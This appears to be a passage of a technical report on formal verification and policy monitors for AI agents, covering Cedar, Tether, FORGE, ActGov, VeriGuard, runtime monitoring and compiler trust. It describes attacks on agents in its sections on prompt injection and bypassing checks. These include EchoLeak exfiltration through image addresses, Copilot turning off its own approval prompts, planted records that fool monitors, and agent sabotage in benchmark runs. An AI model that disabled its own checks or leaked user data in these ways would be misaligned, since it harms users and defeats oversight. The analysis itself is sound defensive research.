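Operators can run the policy engine in two modes. In enforce mode, the gateway blocks the calls that Cedar denies, while in log-only mode it only records Cedar's decisions. Log-only mode is useful for trying out new rules, but if an operator forgets to switch it off, the gateway will let through calls that the rules forbid, even though the engine is verified and the rules are sensible. A customer or auditor who hears that a company "uses AgentCore Policy" should therefore ask which mode it runs in.

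### Checking the engine against its definition

Proving that an engine is correct requires a definition of correct behaviour. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Cedar team wrote this definition in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The definition, or model, is a program that takes rules and a request and returns allow or deny. The engine that customers run is a separate program written in Rust. At the time of the paper, the model had 1,673 lines and the Rust code had 15,693, partly because the Rust code includes optimisations, error messages and a parser that the model leaves out.

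The team proved seven properties of the model. Four concern the verdict: a matching forbid rule always causes a denial, a request that matches no permit rule is denied, every allowed request matches at least one permit rule, and reordering or duplicating rules doesn't change the verdict. The proof of the first is very short because the model returns "allow" only if its list of matching forbid rules is empty. The other three properties cover a shortcut for skipping irrelevant rules, the validator that checks rules for mistakes, and whether every computation finishes.

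About four-fifths of the lines of proof concern the validator, which protects users from a dangerous feature of Cedar. If evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores the rule. If the forbid rule above said `pth` instead of `path`, it would cause an error on every upload, Cedar would ignore it, and the permit rule would let the secret files out. The validator compares each rule with a list of valid names and types, and would reject this one before anyone deployed it. The team proved that a rule that passes the validator never causes a type error, as long as requests also fit the list. Other errors, such as a number growing too large, remain possible.

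These theorems are about the Lean model, so the team uses differential testing to check that the Rust engine behaves the same way. A program generates random rules, data and requests, gives them to both the model and the engine, and compares the answers. If the answers differ, at least one of the two is wrong. Ordinary fuzzing of a permission check has no expected answer to compare against, but here the model supplies one for each input. The team runs each test for six hours a day on every supported version of Cedar, and most tests run millions of inputs.

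Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. Comparing the Rust code with the model exposed ten of those 21. In one, the Rust engine accepted a format for internet addresses that the model rejected. In another, the error was in the model. Testing properties of the Rust code directly exposed the other eleven. One such property is that printing a rule and reading it back leaves it unchanged.

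Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. The most worrying one affected `in`, the operator that tests whether something belongs to a group. A rule might use it to check whether a file belongs to a protected collection, so a mistake could change the engine's decision. The Rust engine implemented the operator incorrectly, and the test generator never produced an input that exposed the error. The generator had other weaknesses too. In a typical run, 35.5 per cent of the conditions it wrote for one kind of test were just "true" or "false", which exercise very little code. The team has fixed all nine bugs and added a better generator.

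The evidence for Cedar's engine is therefore a proof about a small program, the Lean model, plus extensive testing that the larger Rust program behaves the same way. This is much better than ordinary testing, but an attacker may still find an input that the random tests missed. The team considered two ways to remove this risk. Running the Lean model in production would have meant maintaining machine-generated code that is hard to debug. Proving the Rust code correct directly was not feasible, because the tools available in 2024 could not handle a program like this one.

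AWS did this work on its own product, but outsiders can use it as third-party assurance because the model, proofs, engine and test programs are all public. Checking every proof took about three minutes.

### Checking a particular set of rules

Analysts usually use an SMT solver to check whether the rules themselves do what their author wants. This program takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or reports that none exist. The analyst writes a formula that is true only if the policy violates a desired property. Any solution is an example of a violation, and if the solver reports that there is none, the policy has the property for every possible request.

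For the secret-files promise, let C be the user's full set of rules, and let B be a single rule that permits exactly the uploads that should never happen, namely those from the `secrets` folder. The analyst asks whether C and B are disjoint:

for every request x, not (C allows x and B allows x)

The solver searches for a request that both would allow. With the two rules above, it would find none. If someone deleted the forbid rule, it would return a specific request, such as an upload of `secrets/keys.txt`.

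According to *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, the designers limited what Cedar can express so that solvers could analyse it exactly. But a tool that translates rules into formulas can have bugs, and a mistranslation could make a dangerous policy look safe. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) removes much of this risk by proving the translation correct in Lean. The proofs establish that the analysis finds every violation and reports only real ones, provided the solver itself works. They took about 500 hours, on top of about 160 hours for the programs they verify. After that, modelling and verifying five analyses took one working day. These check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether it allows everything another policy does, and whether two policies are equivalent or disjoint. AWS runs a Rust version of the analysis tool in production and compares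 it with the Lean version every day, as it does for the engine.

The checks find mistakes that people easily overlook. When Torlak applied them to eight sample applications, they found possible errors in three. AWS gives the example of a shop that permits bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception and so widens the permission, although adding a condition looks like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now goes through. The analysis labels the new policy "more permissive". An outsider could use the same comparison to review a framework's rules after each update without rereading all of them.

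Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a similar tool in August for CEL, another policy language. The tool is built on a solver called Z3. Google is mainly concerned about rules that AI agents write, since an agent may produce a policy that passes every existing test but fails on other inputs. Amazon's AgentCore likewise runs Cedar's checks on rules that a model has drafted from plain English.

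### When the same command needs two verdicts

AWS presents it as a strength that Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request. This makes Cedar predictable and easy to analyse, but it also limits what Cedar can enforce. Suppose an agent does three things:

1. It uploads a harmless status report to an outside website.
2. It copies a confidential inventory into the report file.
3. It uploads the report again, with exactly the same command as before.

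A good monitor should allow the first upload and deny the second. A stateless engine evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones, so if it receives only the command, it cannot distinguish the two uploads, whose requests are identical. It has to allow both and leak the inventory, or deny both and block legitimate work. The application could track which files are sensitive and pass that information to Cedar with each request, but Cedar would then depend on the tracking code, which Cedar's proofs do not cover.

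A stateful engine takes earlier events into account. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can depend on an agent's past actions, and AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced that AgentCore would support it. A Dogwood rule can forbid uploading any file that the agent copied from the inventory in the past 24 hours. InfoQ (2026) points out that such rules are meaningless without a trustworthy log of events, which is a problem for frameworks that let the agent write its own log.

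Dogwood remembers events but does not keep a record of what each file contains. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file into the report, a rule about direct copies misses it. The author needs a second rule for two copies, a third for three, and so on. *Tether*, the November 2026 paper on a system of the same name, works out how fast the rules multiply. If there are m kinds of copying action and the author wants to cover chains of up to k copies, the number of patterns is

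m + m² + … + mᵏ

With three kinds of action, covering chains of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies would still get through. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory. That would stop chains of any length but would also block a new report unrelated to the inventory.

### How Tether follows the data

Tether, by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, attaches a label to each file and updates the labels whenever data moves. Security researchers call this information-flow control, and the idea dates from the 1970s. Tether's labels for confidentiality form a ladder:

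Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret

A second, separate label records whether data comes from a trusted source.

Tether also has to find out what a command does, which is hard to tell from its text. A command that runs a Python script, for example, could do almost anything. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the requests the command makes to the operating system, and holds any outgoing network traffic. It translates these records into a list of simple actions, such as "copy this file there" or "upload this file to that site", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

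In the example, the inventory starts out as Sensitive and the report as Public. The labels then change as follows:

| Step | Action | Inventory afterwards | Report afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy the inventory into the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Upload the report again | Sensitive | Sensitive | Deny |

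The first and third commands are identical, but the report's label changed between them. If the agent had passed the inventory through ten temporary files, each copy would have carried the label, and the verdict would have been the same. The agent could still copy a public template into a new file and upload that.

In mathematical terms, Tether keeps track of a state with three parts:

S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩

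T is the context taint, the label of everything the agent has read so far. P is the agent's privilege, either ordinary user or administrator. σ gives the label of every resource, so σ(report) is the label of the report's contents. (It also covers details such as a file's size and location, because a file name can contain a secret too.) The symbol ⊔ combines two labels, and on a simple ladder it picks the higher one. Copying a file from a source to a destination d changes the state like this:

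⟨T, P, σ⟩ → ⟨T, P, σ with σ(d) replaced by σ(source) ⊔ loc(d)⟩

Here loc(d) is the label on the location of the destination folder. The source's label replaces the destination's because copying overwrites the destination's contents. T stays the same because the agent can copy a file without seeing its contents. Reading a file raises T to T ⊔ σ(file), and anything the agent then writes is at least as confidential as T. When the agent appends to a file, the old contents remain, so Tether combines the old and new labels.

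The rule for uploads is then short. In its simplest form, it is:

on upload(source, site): if σ(source) ≤ Public then allow, else deny

A fuller version tests T ⊔ σ(source), because an agent that has read a confidential file could copy its contents into a harmless one. This makes the monitor safer but less precise, because once an agent has read one Sensitive file, Tether blocks it from uploading even a public file to an outside site.

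### What Tether's authors proved

Some of Tether's theorems hold for every policy that can be written in its language. Adding a permissive rule cannot undo another rule's denial. No rule can override a policy that the author has marked as required. Changing the order of the rules does not affect the verdict, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged.

Others concern the particular policy that the researchers used in their experiments, which has 24 rules. They proved seven invariants, which are properties that hold after any sequence of allowed actions, however long. The closest to the secret-files promise is the one they call "no exfiltration". Let o be a piece of information on the machine at the start, let h be a host on the network, and let o ⇝ h mean that o flows to h at some point. Then:

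if σ₀(o) = Secret and o ⇝ h, then h is local

σ₀ is the label at the start. In plain words, information that was Secret at the start can flow only to hosts on the local network. The definition of o ⇝ h does not refer to the labels at all. The theorem therefore does more than confirm that the labels obey the rules. It shows that, within the mathematical model, the labels keep up with the data.

A second invariant guarantees that Secret data never enters the agent's context, as long as the context contains none at the start. One part of the proof considers the only two kinds of action that can raise T, which are reading a resource and receiving data from the network. The policy denies both if the data's label is Secret. So if T is at most Sensitive before an allowed action, the new value T ⊔ σ(source) is also at most Sensitive, because it combines two labels that are each at most Sensitive.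 Applying the same reasoning to each later action, a method called induction, extends the result to sequences of any length.

The difference between these invariants matters if the framework uses a hosted model, because the model's provider receives whatever the agent reads. Tether monitors the agent's commands but not the framework's connection to the model, and its policy lets the agent read Sensitive files. A Sensitive file can therefore reach the provider without breaking any rule. Users can prevent this by labeling the file Secret, which stops the agent from reading it.

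Tether's policy language is part of Lean, and the prototype runs the same definition that the theorems describe, so it does not need Cedar's differential tests. The researchers expect that a faster version would need a separate engine in a language such as Rust, along with tests like Cedar's to check that the engine matches the Lean definition. They used a language model to write the proofs of the invariants. This does not weaken the proofs, because Lean checks every step.

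The theorems start from the list of simple actions, and no proof shows that Tether derives that list correctly. The researchers tested this step instead, by generating random plans for moving data between files, carrying out each plan with randomly chosen commands, and checking whether the resulting labels and verdict matched the plan. They also had an AI agent try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the gaps it found. This is encouraging, but ten tasks is a small sample, and a second model discarded any attempt outside what Tether is designed to track.

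### Results on recorded runs

*Tether* reports tests on two benchmarks of recorded agent sessions: MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering in realistic production environments. In some sessions the agent only did its assigned job, and in others it also pursued a harmful goal. The researchers replayed each session step by step and compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions. They ran auto mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

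| Benchmark and monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest: Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: auto mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: auto mode with policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena: Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena: auto mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
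| LinuxArena: auto mode with policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs, which by the rule of three suggests that it would miss fewer than about 0.9 per cent of similar ones. This figure warrants caution because the 199 harmful runs in the first benchmark share four harmful goals, so they are far from independent. The recorded agents also had no information about Tether and could not adapt to it. Finally, the researchers refined the shared policy by running it on traces from the benchmarks, so the final test was not entirely separate from the policy's development.

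The most important qualification is that the table includes only runs in which Tether could track every action. *Tether* gives the excluded runs as percentages without counts, and its wording leaves unclear what total they are percentages of. They fall into three groups:

- Some runs need a judgement about meaning. An agent that sabotages a file it has permission to edit moves no data to a forbidden place, so no rule about data flows can catch it. This group makes up 28.2 per cent for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent for LinuxArena.
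- Others involve databases or programs that keep running in the background. They account for a further 36.3 and 71.5 per cent. Tether can detect these actions and block them or ask the user, but it cannot yet follow data through them.
- The researchers left out an unstated number of runs that they could not replay faithfully, for example because they could not imitate an outside service.

The transition rules suggest why databases are difficult. Sending data to a service does not change any label, so a Sensitive entry written to a database could be read back with the database's own, lower label. Blocking all databases would prevent this, but many software projects need one. The selection also makes the comparison with auto mode somewhat unfair, since a language model can try to judge sabotage and Tether cannot.

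Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected system files that were not requested in the task, and seven from contact with websites not listed in it. The researchers argue that Tether was right to stop these, and a user might well agree. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine. The operating system's records show that the search opened a secret file, but not whether the agent used it, so Tether assumes that it did.

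Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden when attacks are rare. Overall, Tether wrongly blocked 4.7 per cent of benign runs here. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 is harmful, users will see about 470 false alarms for each real attack. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, so a system that asks the user instead of blocking could lose much of its benefit.

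### Two other designs

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which labels events instead of files. It builds a graph of every message, tool call and result, with links showing which events may have influenced which. The rules use these links, so an event carries a secret if it is a sensitive input or depends on another event that carries a secret. Because this definition refers to itself, one rule covers chains of any length, the property Dogwood lacks.

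One of FORGE's example rules blocks a message to an outsider if it depends on both sensitive data and untrusted input. This suits prompt injection but is too weak for the secret-files promise, because an agent could leak a file by mistake, with no attacker involved, without breaking the rule. A user could fix this by dropping the untrusted-input condition. A harder problem is that FORGE monitors the tool call and its result, but not what happens inside a shell command, so it works best with tools whose effects are clear. It also treats each of the model's messages as depending on everything in the conversation so far. On AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

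ActGov, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe, reduces each proposed action to a short form with a fixed set of possible answers. The form records, for example, whether the action sends data out, whether the user's task calls for this tool, and where each argument came from. Since the number of possible forms is finite, Z3 can check the whole policy before anyone uses it. It searches for a form r and a verdict v such that

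the policy gives verdict v on form r, and this breaks a safety requirement

If no such pair exists, the policy is ready to deploy, and the decisions at run time are simple and fast. However, a language model fills in some of the answers. If the model records that an address came from the user when it came from a hostile email, the policy can produce the wrong decision even though the proof is correct. An outsider would have to test how often the model makes that mistake.

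In tests with four models, ActGov let through no attacks on AgentDojo and at most 0.7 per cent on a harder benchmark, AgentDyn. Without any defence, 3.1 to 6.9 per cent of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 3.6 to 11.1 per cent on AgentDyn. ActGov's policies worked poorly on unfamiliar tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, it completed 76.7 per cent of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks without a defence, 60 per cent with a policy developed on AgentDyn, and only 10 per cent with a policy developed on AgentDojo. Users are likely to switch off a policy that blocks nearly everything, even if it stops attacks.

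### Getting every action to the engine

None of these systems comes with a proof that every action reaches the engine. Palumbo and colleagues state this as a condition of their guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues assume it. AWS says that AgentCore Policy intercepts all traffic through its gateways, but a coding agent with a shell on the user's laptop can open a file and contact a website without going through a gateway in Amazon's cloud. For such an agent, AgentCore Policy could control the remote tools but could not enforce the secret-files promise.

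A developer can make it easier to prove that every action is checked by removing the ways around the check. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, which runs scripts in a small language that has no access to files or the network. Scripts can reach the machine only through operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each one against a Cedar policy. To confirm that nothing bypasses the check, a reviewer would mainly need to examine Rex and the language's interpreter, not every script that an agent might write. But the agent cannot run ordinary programs. A coding agent has to run compilers, test suites and package installers that other people wrote, so it needs a monitor that can watch any program, as Tether tries to do, or a sandbox that blocks every route around the check.

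## What the proofs assume and how far verification can extend

A formal proof shows that a property holds if certain assumptions are true. For a policy engine that guards secret files, four assumptions matter most. The formal rule has to match what the user wants, the engine has to receive a correct description of each action, every action has to go through the engine, and the operating system, compiler and proof checker have to work. Each of these assumptions has failed in practice or in an experiment, and none of the failures came from a mistake in a proof.

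### Whether the rule matches what the user wants

Most people cannot write formal rules, so researchers have tried having a language model write them. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a Google system that starts from a request in ordinary language, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A model writes a short Python function that allows or denies an action, plus a separate list of conditions that the function must satisfy. It then looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. After some automatic tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

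{pre} policy {post}

A successful proof means that if the conditions in "pre" hold before the function runs, the function will finish and the conditions in "post" will hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model uses Nagini's error report to revise the function or the conditions.

The weakness is that a model derives both the function and the conditions from its interpretation of the same request. Suppose a user wants to stop secret files from leaving by email. The model might write a function that denies any email with an attachment from the `secrets` folder, and a condition that requires the same thing. The proof succeeds, but the agent can still paste a secret file's contents into the body of an email.

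Somebody therefore has to confirm that the rule is the one the user wanted. Miculicich and colleagues leave this to the user and acknowledge that the soundness of the verification is "contingent upon manual validation by the user". But someone who needed a model to write the rule may be unable to read it, and the model's questions cover only the ambiguities it detected. If no user is available, VeriGuard picks the most plausible interpretation and proceeds, so nobody confirms the rule.

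VeriGuard's test results don't show how much formal verification contributes. On a benchmark of attacks on agents, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate to zero, from between 49.9 and 63.7 per cent depending on the model. But asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy did the same. VeriGuard interfered less with ordinary work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, agents completed 63.3 per cent of their tasks, compared with 40.2 per cent under the simpler defence. When VeriGuard's components were added one at a time, attack success reached zero before formal verification was added.

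Mismatches between a formal statement and its intended meaning are common in mathematics, where they are easier to measure. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. In another case, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

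A permission rule can fail in the same way. A theorem about files labelled both Secret and Public is worthless if no file can have both labels. An auditor can catch this error by asking a solver to find a request that satisfies the rule's premise. Examples can also help users who can't read a formula. They can look at ten actions that a rule would allow and ten that it would block, and notice if one is on the wrong list.

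### How actions are described to the engine

A policy engine receives only a description of an action, such as the name of a tool and its arguments. VeriGuard uses a language model to extract these details from the agent's text. In an example from its prompts, the text identifies one email recipient only by name, but the extracted list gives that person a full email address that appears nowhere in the text. A rule against outside addresses would then be applied to a guessed address.

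Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much such descriptions matter. They replayed recorded agent sessions through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against rules about the past. The sessions came mainly from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. The researchers wrote five general rules, each of which requires approval before one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The rule for destroying data is

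for every action a: destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time

The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC attacks and 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless runs. The researchers consider this good enough to select sessions for human review but not to block actions automatically.

The monitor worked correctly. Three other monitors, including one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same number of STAC attacks. The problem was in the recordings, because an AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and gets no later turn to approve anything. The condition "approved earlier" was therefore always false, and the rules flagged every action of a risky kind, which a list of keywords could have done. In banking tasks, where moving money is often the whole job, they flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2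 per cent of harmless runs. The recordings also lack real timestamps, so they cannot be used to test a rule such as "the user consented within the past 24 hours".

Even labelling the actions was error-prone. The researchers classified tools by keywords in their names, which matched hand-assigned labels for 47 of 54 tools. At first, the letters "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched tools for the messaging service Slack, so those tools were counted as approvals. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

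More detailed records allowed better rules. The general rule about money, used alone, flagged 79.2 per cent of successful banking attacks and 44 per cent of harmless runs. A narrower version, which flagged only transfers to payees who had not appeared earlier in the account data, caught 70 per cent of the attacks and flagged 24 per cent of harmless runs. That comparison uses just 25 harmless runs, but the narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms in a pool of 700 harmless runs from many models.

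Attackers could corrupt those records. When the researchers planted one line of text that looked like an account entry, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94 per cent of the banking runs it had previously flagged. The same method worked for 99 per cent of flagged email recipients. The researchers then counted a payee as known only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned the name. After that change, the planted lines never worked, and the rule's other results stayed the same. An attacker who controls the account service itself could still succeed.

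The original and corrected rules gave identical results on ordinary recordings, so testing without a simulated attacker cannot distinguish them. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the records contain as on what the rule language can express. Their main detection rates are a poor guide to a deployed product, because they come from an old model, GPT-4o, and the monitor was never used to block a live agent, but the conclusion about records should still apply. They propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data and the approval it relies on. A framework has all of these when it calls a tool, so its maker could log them with little extra work.

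### Harm that breaks no rule

Even with perfect descriptions, a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. For example, an engine may come with a proof that no sequence of allowed actions sends a secret file out. An agent could still delete every secret file or give the user a false summary of them. A rule against deletion would prevent the first harm, but the second is harder to prevent because it lies in the meaning of the text. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29 per cent of STAC cases are of this second type. On R-Judge, a benchmark with many cases of misinformation and unsafe advice, their rules flagged only 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records, along with 16.3 per cent of the safe ones.

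Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, tries to avoid needing a complete list of rules by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan and reads the same kinds of material but never obeys instructions hidden in it. An agent has "relative integrity" if an attacker can make it do only what the attacker could also make the reference agent do, perhaps by writing different material.

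Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the invoice. If the agent obeys an instruction to send Mallory a second payment, it violates the property, because the reference makes only one payment. But if it obeys an instruction to change the payee from Bob to Mallory, the property still holds, because the reference would also have paid Mallory if the invoice had named her. The user loses money in both cases. Dongol argues that the weakness lies in the plan, which pays whoever the invoice names, and should be fixed there. That is reasonable, but it still depends on someone recognizing the weakness.

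### Actions that go round the check

Dongol also analyses two published attacks that show how an agent can escape a check. In one, a comment in a source file instructed GitHub Copilot to switch off its own approval prompts and then run a command. Copilot could change the settings meant to restrain it, which violates Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

In the other attack, EchoLeak, an attacker's email contained instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data in the web address of an image in its answer. The program that displayed the answer fetched the image, which sent the data to the attacker. An engine that checked only tool calls would not have stopped this, because the agent didn't call a tool to send the data. A proof that every action goes through the engine would therefore have to cover the settings file and every program that handles the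 agent's output, including the one that displays it.

### The software underneath the proof

Ten AI agents wrote a compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result recovers the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes setting another agent to attack the program. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs need.

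To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. Computers usually do this kind of sum modulo 2⁶⁴, which means that the total starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. A file of only 156 bytes could claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, which gives

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23 ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The runtime reserved about 23 bytes, and the program then read more data than that into the space. The attacking agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which no theorems covered. Tether's prototype also runs as Lean code, so its guarantee presumably depends on the same runtime.

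Cedar's production engine depends on the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a search for bugs that break a program's implicit rules without causing a failure that automated tools would detect. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) reports that the researchers asked Claude to prove that Rust guarantees memory safety. Claude returned dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. The bug behind that program had been in the compiler for more than seven years, which suggests that ordinary code rarely triggers it. Cedar is therefore unlikely to trigger it by accident, but a malicious contributor could use it to hide an attack in code that looks safe.

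The same search found over 100 flaws in the Linux component that checks whether small programs, known as eBPF programs, are safe to run inside the kernel. Sandboxes and Tether both depend on the kernel, so a flaw there could undermine either.

The proof checker is probably the least worrying of these components. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that its code is short and verified. Outsiders can reduce the remaining risk by running a second, independently written checker on the same proof.

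### From seL4 to 123 libraries

For a long time, the labor required was the main reason not to verify more of a product. The classic example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires. According to Kleppmann, the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At that rate, verifying a coding agent with half a million lines of code would take over 1,100 person-years.

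Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem that greatly reduced the human effort needed for verification. The project began with existing fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software. Each test is a small program that passes an input to a library. Fuzzing tries only a sample of the possible inputs, whereas Claude proved a theorem about all inputs under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

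The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

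These theorems are much weaker than the one for seL4. A permission checker that answered "allow" to every request could satisfy them. The proofs also cover only the chosen entry points, in single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a mathematical model of Linux. Most laptops and servers have x86 or ARM chips, which run different machine code. Claude did prove a stronger result for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, showing that it follows the published standard for the format, but this was possible because the standard already existed.

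Work on more common chips has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the whole execution of one x86 program on Linux. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the messaging app Signal's core library from its unmodified ARM machine code. Working from machine code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, because the proof is about the compiler's output.

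Lean checks the 6.5 million lines of the Signal proof, and Google DeepMind has published them for others to check, so nobody has to read them all. But reviewers do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the chip behaves, which people helped to write. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is three times the length of seL4's C code, so reviewers still have a lot to read carefully even when proofs are easier to produce.

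### Which parts of a framework suit proof

Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, into formal languages, which led to 16 sets of proposed fixes for bugs and timing errors. The library remains unverified, because any proofs apply to Claude's translation, which may differ from the code. On one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models' formal descriptions of real systems scored near 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code. When asked to describe the database Etcd, Claude produced something close to a specification from the research paper behind Etcd's main algorithm.

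Whether a part of a framework suits proof now depends mostly on whether someone can state precisely what it should do:

| Part of the framework | A property to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Parser for tool calls and settings | It never crashes, and it follows the format's standard | The proof must cover the machine code that users run |
| Policy engine | Any matching deny rule blocks the action | The rule itself may be wrong |
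| File permission check | It denies every path that leads into `secrets` | A link can change between the check and the read |
| Loop that runs tools | No action starts before its check has finished | A proof about a simplified model may not fit the code |
| Reader of shell commands | It interprets each command exactly as the shell does | Shells differ, and their standard is written in English |
| Summaries, memory and approval prompts | No precise property is available | Success depends on meaning and on how people respond |

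Parsers, policy engines and permission checks are the best candidates for formal verification because they are small and each computes an answer from inputs that a specification can list. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, expects developers to build future systems around verifiable components of this sort. The shell-command reader is a worse candidate, even though many permission systems depend on one. Having the operating system restrict what a command can do is probably safer than trying to prove that a framework interprets the command correctly. Outsiders still need to test summaries and approval prompts with real tasks and real people, because nobody has defined a faithful summary or a clear warning in terms that a proof checker could use.

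## Checking that the installed package matches the published source

An audit or proof of source code applies only to the files that were examined. Users usually install a package built from those files by compiling them, compressing them or bundling them with other people's libraries. If an attacker adds code during or after the build, the installed framework can steal files even if the audit was correct. This happened to the LiteLLM library in March 2026. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* explains that the library's public source stayed clean, so an audit of that source would have found nothing.

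Malicious code in a package also bypasses every permission rule, because it runs with the user's access and never calls the policy engine.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a program may contain a backdoor even if you build it yourself from clean source. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that a machine can run, is itself built by an earlier compiler. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. The first added a secret password to the Unix login program when the compiler built it. The second added both alterations to the new compiler when the compiler built a clean copy of its own source. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source of either program.

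David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler of unrelated origin. Call the suspect compiler A, its source s and the second compiler T. The tester compiles s twice:

X = s compiled by T

Y = s compiled by X

Suppose A is an installed compiler and s is its published source code. A second compiler, T, compiles s to produce X, and X then compiles s to produce Y. X and A contain different bytes because T generates different machine code, but if A was faithfully built from s, both carry out the instructions in s and should behave identically. Y should therefore match, byte for byte, what A produces when it compiles s. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, unless T contains the same hidden malicious code. Assuming it doesn't is fairly modest, since T can have other faults. The method works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input,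 and someone still has to read s to check for malicious code.

A subverted compiler is probably not the main worry for users of agent frameworks, because the attackers in the cases below had much easier ways to get in.

### What a signature, a provenance record and a rebuild each prove

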